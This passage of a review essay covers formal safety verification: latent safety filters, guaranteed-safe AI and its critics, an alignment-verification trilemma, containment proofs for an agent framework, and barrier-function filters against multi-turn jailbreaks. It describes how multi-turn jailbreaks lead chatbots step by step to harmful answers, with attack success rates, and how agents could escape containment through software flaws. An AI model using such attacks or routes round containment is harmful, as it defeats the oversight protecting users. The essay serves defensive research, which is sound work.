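UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed. The difference was larger with a real robot playing Jenga. When the researchers replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower, it fell in 82% of the replays with a filter that guarded only against known failures, and in 8% with UNISafe.

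### Familiar states can still be unsafe

Data can include crashes, so a state close to the data isn't necessarily safe. Castañeda and colleagues require that demonstrations contain no state from which failure is inevitable, and leave it to the demonstrator to ensure this. Seo and colleagues instead label failures in the data.

A learned model can also be wrong in states that its data cover. Kang and colleagues concede this and defend the condition as simple and widely used. Seo and colleagues list it among their method's limitations and don't claim a formal guarantee for the whole filter.

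The estimate of what is familiar can also be wrong. If a density model gives C a share of 0.15 instead of 0.02, the lowest share after moving from A becomes 0.15, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 permits the move. Seo and colleagues tested filters on a simulated car, using data that contained no failures. A filter based on the density of latent states kept the car safe in 64% of runs, compared with 77% for one based on the density of states and actions together and 97% for UNISafe. UNISafe also needs the right limit, as raising it by 0.3 cut the filter's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states from 94% to 71%.

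Compression adds another source of error. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe state can have the same latent state, in which case the filter has to treat them alike. A proof about latent states therefore doesn't automatically apply to the real system.

Other work from 2026 tries to allow for these errors. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with the next observation and becomes more conservative when the errors grow. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) treats the model's errors as disturbances and calibrates their limits on 200 separate runs. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) warns that a certificate trained only on existing data may fail in states that later controllers reach. It therefore gives half the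 training weight to states from the data, a third to states drawn uniformly from the permitted region, and a sixth to states chosen as likely to violate the certificate.

### What staying close to the data costs

The best behaviour may lie outside the data. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026), which concerns medical decisions, notes that a policy could perform better by leaving the data if its model were perfect. With an imperfect model, doing so can cause catastrophic failures. To address the drawback of staying within the data, Kang and colleagues use the largest invariant set for each threshold and let the user choose the threshold. But as the motionless hopper shows, a strict threshold can still prevent the system from doing its task.

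More varied data reduce this drawback. In another car test, Seo and colleagues combined 1,000 expert runs with different numbers of random ones. With 50 random runs, UNISafe classified states as safe or unsafe with 93% accuracy, compared with 84% for the filter based only on labelled failures. With 500 random runs, both reached 97%. However, the car was in a failure state in 6.7% of that larger dataset, and such failures would be expensive to collect with real cars.

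These filters also depend on the system starting in a familiar state and on nothing pushing it into an unfamiliar one. Seo and colleagues assume both, and add a rule that the robot stops and asks for human help if even the fallback action is too uncertain. This rule requires a safe way to stop, which a robot arm beside a tower of blocks usually has but an aircraft in flight doesn't.

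## Do these methods apply to large models and agents?

A language model that answers questions or operates software is also part of a closed loop. Each token (a word or part of a word) it produces becomes part of its next input, and so do the responses from a user or another program. Such a loop can in theory have an inductive invariant, but the networks are far too large for today's verifiers, and nobody has a formal definition of harm or a transition model of the open world.

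### Three obstacles

The controllers in the 2026 reachability competition have at most 1,000 neurons, and therefore at most about 250,000 weights. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) uses several language models, and even a small one, Llama-3-8B, has about 30,000 times as many weights. Verifiers that analyse a network without its environment can handle larger image classifiers, but mostly for inputs in a small box around a single photograph. A small box around the numbers that encode a prompt usually contains no other prompt. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens. A 500-token answer also takes 500 runs of the network, each of which depends on the ones before.

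The second obstacle is writing the specification. Hu and colleagues show a conversation in which a chatbot refuses to explain how a firework company makes bombs. The user then asks about working at such a company, its production process, and how that process differs from making a bomb, and the chatbot answers each question. Whether a reply is harmful can therefore depend on the whole conversation, and no known formula captures this. Hu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, score each reply from 1 to 5. A proof based on those scores would show only that GPT-4o never rates a reply as harmful.

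*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) goes further and argues that safety through machine learning is logically impossible. Engineers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but according to Yao, the examples needed to teach a safety rule could only come from a complete list. This doesn't follow, because a safety property can be much simpler than the behaviour it constrains. Nobody can list the right steering command for every camera image, but "the aircraft stays on the runway" is easy to write down. Yao's argument is stronger for a rule like "avoid harm", which can't be defined so briefly.

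The third obstacle is the environment. An inductive proof has to cover every state that can follow an action. Equations of motion describe what a car does after it brakes, but if an agent sends an email, the next state depends on who reads it and what they decide to do. A model of the environment that allows every possible reaction would be sound, but it would rarely let anyone prove that nothing bad follows.

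### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building the missing parts. Their approach has three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof anyone can check. The world model and safety specification correspond to the transition relation and safety property in the rest of this field. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also argue that the main alternatives to their approach are inadequate.

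Dalrymple's central argument is that a system tested in only some states may have learned a rule that works there and fails elsewhere. Ruling this out requires an argument that the tested property holds in every state. He cites the yearly competition for network verifiers as evidence that such arguments are possible. He doesn't expect anyone to prove that a catastrophe can't happen by unlucky coincidence, and aims instead for guaranteed bounds on its probability.

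The logic is right, as networks A and B illustrate, but "every state" means every state of the world model, so the proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out.

Critics of Dalrymple and colleagues mostly doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. One called the plan to write an interpretable model as predictive as the AI itself "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour. This critic also thought that a cautious model wouldn't help much. Suppose an AI writes software and the specification forbids undiscovered security holes. A model that can't distinguish code with such holes from safe code has to reject both, so nobody could run any of it. Making the distinction probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI has.

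A defender of the plan replied that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. Similarly, a proof that an AI never communicates outside a trusted channel might not need a detailed model of the world. The critic answered that a few variables can depend on almost anything else, and that existing tools handle cases like the bridge. For the critic, the important question was whether a new world model would allow useful proofs that are impossible today. The defender suggested a detailed model of the human body, which nobody has yet but which could show whether a chemical is harmful to ingest.

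The defender and the critic also disagreed about how to build the model. The defender said that people could train a network to predict the relevant variables instead of writing the model by hand. The critic asked why a trained model that nobody can interpret would give any guarantee. The defender conceded that one might not trust such a model much without some theoretical guarantee about its learning. Certificates for learned dynamics have the same problem.

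One critic doubted that anyone could prove much about a model's predictions if the model takes too much computation to run on many inputs. An inductive proof avoids long simulations, but it still has to cover every candidate state. Another critic thought the world model would have too many states for tools that begin by listing them. Dalrymple replied that one can group infinitely many states into finitely many sets and still get sound bounds on probabilities. The bounds might be too loose to justify using the AI, in which case nobody would deploy it. He doesn't expect existing methods to scale, but hopes AI systems will help search for proofs. He agrees that finding a good framework for world models is the hard part.

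### Does a trilemma rule out verified alignment?

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no amount of engineering will produce a full guarantee. The paper calls an AI system aligned if its alignment score is high enough. A verification procedure takes a system as input and outputs "aligned" or "unaligned". Agarwal wants the procedure to have three properties: soundness, completeness (it certifies every aligned system, over the full range of inputs) and tractability (its running time grows at most polynomially with the system's size).

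The trilemma is that no procedure can have all three. The argument assumes that the class of systems includes large ReLU networks and that, for any finite set of inputs, there are an aligned system and an unaligned one that behave identically on that set.

The first theorem is that no sound and complete procedure can be tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows because exact verification is NP-complete, and the standard assumption is that NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable by Rice's theorem, which extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. Agarwal notes that the undecidability result doesn't apply to deployed language models, because their maximum input length and numerical precision are fixed.

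By the second theorem, a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete. A tractable procedure can test only a limited number of inputs. By the second assumption, some aligned system and some misaligned one produce the same outputs on all of those inputs, so the procedure must give both the same answer. Since a sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, it must reject the aligned one too.

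This is correct for a procedure that only runs the system and looks at the outputs. But under Agarwal's definition the procedure receives the system itself, and network verifiers read the weights. In the paper's example, a classifier outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 for the rest, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests at 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06, but a procedure that reads θ can check alignment with one comparison.

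Agarwal also claims that the two theorems are independent, so the second would hold even if NP-complete problems had fast algorithms. This is false for procedures that read the weights. A fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem would quickly answer any query with linear conditions about a ReLU network, including queries about infinitely many inputs. The trilemma follows from the first theorem alone, which is that no procedure can have all three properties.

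The paper limits its main claim to open-ended or unbounded inputs and recommends bounded regions as one alternative. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete even on bounded regions, so the first theorem applies there too. Bounding the region makes a sound and fast check possible, but the check will sometimes return "unknown" for a true property.

Agarwal's experiment shows this kind of failure. It uses a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, trained to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval bound propagation proved this for boxes covering up to 49% of that square but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. For the whole square, it guaranteed an output of only 0.0002 or more. Agarwal presents the result as the gap that the second theorem predicts, but plain intervals are loose even on a network with two hidden units. The 32 units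 divide the input plane into at most 529 regions, and the network is affine on each, so an exact verifier could settle whether the output stays at or above 0.5 on the whole square by checking every region.

Like other hardness results, the trilemma is about the worst case, whereas developers need a proof only for the network they deploy. If the proof fails, they can retrain, as Mandal and colleagues did. The trilemma's restriction to the worst case doesn't make this approach feasible for a language model. Agarwal sensibly advises stating with every safety claim which of the three properties it gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out.

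### A proof about the software around the model

An *agent framework* is the program that passes information to a language model and carries out the actions the model chooses. It is ordinary software, so engineers can verify it with ordinary methods. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) verified PocketFlow, a minimal framework, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. To their knowledge, this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework.

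In the proof, the language model is a procedure with no content that can return any action of a given type. PocketFlow's interface has four kinds of action. Whatever sequence of actions the model returns, the verified program maintains three invariants:

- Every file it reads is in the permitted workspace.
- Every tool it calls is on an approved list.
- The number of steps stays within a limit.

If the program keeps a log of the files it has read, the first invariant says that every file in the log is in the workspace. The log starts empty, so the invariant holds at the start. At each step the model may request any file. If the file is in the workspace, the program reads it and adds it to the log. Otherwise the program refuses and the log stays the same. The invariant therefore still holds after each step, whatever the model requests, so it is inductive, and the proof doesn't depend on the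 model's size, training data or goals. A shield similarly keeps a system safe even if the controller acts at random.

Moon and Varshney first prove the properties for a simple abstract version of the program. They then show that the detailed version starts in a matching state and that each of its steps matches an abstract step with the same action. By induction, any sequence of actions that is safe in the abstract version is safe in the detailed one. Dafny then translates the verified code into Python.

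The guarantee depends on what Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*, which means the agent can affect the outside world only through the verified interface. The proof doesn't cover an agent that gets around the interface through a bug in Python, the operating system or the hardware. They mention a Linux kernel flaw that went unnoticed for nearly ten years and recommend also running the framework inside a sandbox. They say the guarantee doesn't weaken as models get more capable. That is true of the theorem, but a more capable model may be better at finding such flaws, so effect exclusivity may become a less safe assumption.

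The interface also has to be narrow. If the approved tools include one that runs arbitrary commands, the second invariant still holds but rules out very little. A rule can restrict whom the agent emails, but these methods can't ensure that those emails are truthful. Moon and Varshney exclude all such properties of content, including deception and manipulation.

Specifications can also be wrong. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs, and ran this process four times, on two agent programs. The process included checking that the proof fails if someone removes most of the invariant or inserts a plausible mistake. All the proofs succeeded, and Dafny took at most 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

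But the second program, which retrieves documents before it answers, didn't fit the specification template. When the specification-writing model could see the program's code, it left the template's record empty. Any claim about all the entries in an empty record is true, so Dafny accepted a proof that placed no restriction on the program's retrievals, and none of the checks caught the problem. When the model couldn't see the code, it used the record to represent the retrievals, so the property did restrict them.

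### Barrier functions for conversations

Hu and colleagues try to apply invariance to the content of a conversation. In a *multi-turn jailbreak*, like the firework example, a user leads a model towards a harmful answer through a series of harmless-looking questions. A reply can be safe in itself and still leave the conversation in a state where some reasonable next question gets a harmful answer. The conversation is then like a car that hasn't crashed but can no longer stop in time. They look for a smaller set of safe replies that no next question leads out of.

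Their method works as follows:

1. An existing network turns each question and each reply into a list of 768 numbers.
2. A second network learns to update a state, also 768 numbers, after every question. This serves as the transition model of the conversation.
3. A third network, the safety predictor, takes the state and the next question and estimates whether the reply will be harmful.
4. If the predictor's score is above a threshold, the system blocks the question before it reaches the language model.

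The barrier function is the predictor's worst score over all the questions the user might reasonably ask next. Hu and colleagues prove that the conversation stays safe if this function is negative now and remains negative after every possible next question.

However, they don't verify that their trained networks meet this condition. Training penalises violations in recorded conversations, and it considers only the questions that existing attack methods produced, which are assumed to be the worst of all possible next questions. Even in those conversations, the penalty for the next state leaves out the last three turns, where the attack may already have succeeded. The invariance is therefore a training goal, and even if the condition were verified, it would apply only to the learned model of the conversation.

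The experiments show that this is far from an invariant. The table gives the success rates of three attack methods with and without the filter.

| Language model | Filter | ActorAttack | Crescendo | Opposite-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | no | 58.5% | 56.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 4.0% | 23.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | no | 60.0% | 56.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 3.5% | 26.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 20.0% | 21.5% | 9.5% |
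| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.0% | 12.0% | 4.5% |

The filter helps a lot, and it works on models other than GPT-3.5, which supplied the training conversations. But a true invariant for these conversations would have reduced every figure to zero, and these models are old by 2026 standards. At the threshold used in the table, the filter also blocked many harmless questions, which lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a general knowledge test from 66% to 47%. A looser threshold kept the score at 64.5% but let through two to three times as many attacks.

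*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies a similar idea inside the language model. It trains classifiers to recognise unsafe internal states, treats them as control barrier functions, and pushes the model's internal state towards the safe region during text generation. In one test, the harmful rate was 0.86 with five-layer classifiers and 2.89 with linear ones. The safe region is again learned, and the paper leaves making it more robust for future work.

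### What developers offer instead

Developers of the largest models rely on *safety cases* and evaluations. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which examines the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, cites Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and a template for a "cyber inability argument". An inability argument is meant to show that a model can't cause a certain kind of serious harm, whatever it tries to do. The evidence is typically that the model fails tasks an attacker would need to complete, even when testers try hard to help it succeed. This doesn't require a formal definition of harm, but it relies on a limited number of tests and no longer works once the model can do the tasks.

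Agarwal examined several safety claims from developers' own documents. In its report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI said that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts that this accurately describes OpenAI's tests but notes that it does not limit how the model might respond to other requests. The claims date from 2022 and 2023, but according to Agarwal, all the alignment evaluations in use in 2026 provide this kind of statistical evidence.

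Moon and Varshney mention two newer methods that give firmer numbers. C³LLM computes confidence intervals for how often a model fails in conversations drawn from a given distribution. BEAVER computes guaranteed bounds for rules that, once broken, stay broken whatever text follows, such as a ban on phone numbers. Suppose that for one prompt, unfinished outputs with a total probability of 3% already contain a phone number, and finished outputs with a total probability of 90% contain none. The chance that the model prints a phone number is then between 3% and 10%. The bound is certain, but it applies only to that prompt and to a rule that a program can check.

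A safety case can also include a proof. For an agent that handles medical records, a containment proof could support the claim that the agent never opens files outside its workspace. The developer would still need tests to support the claim that the agent's summaries are accurate.
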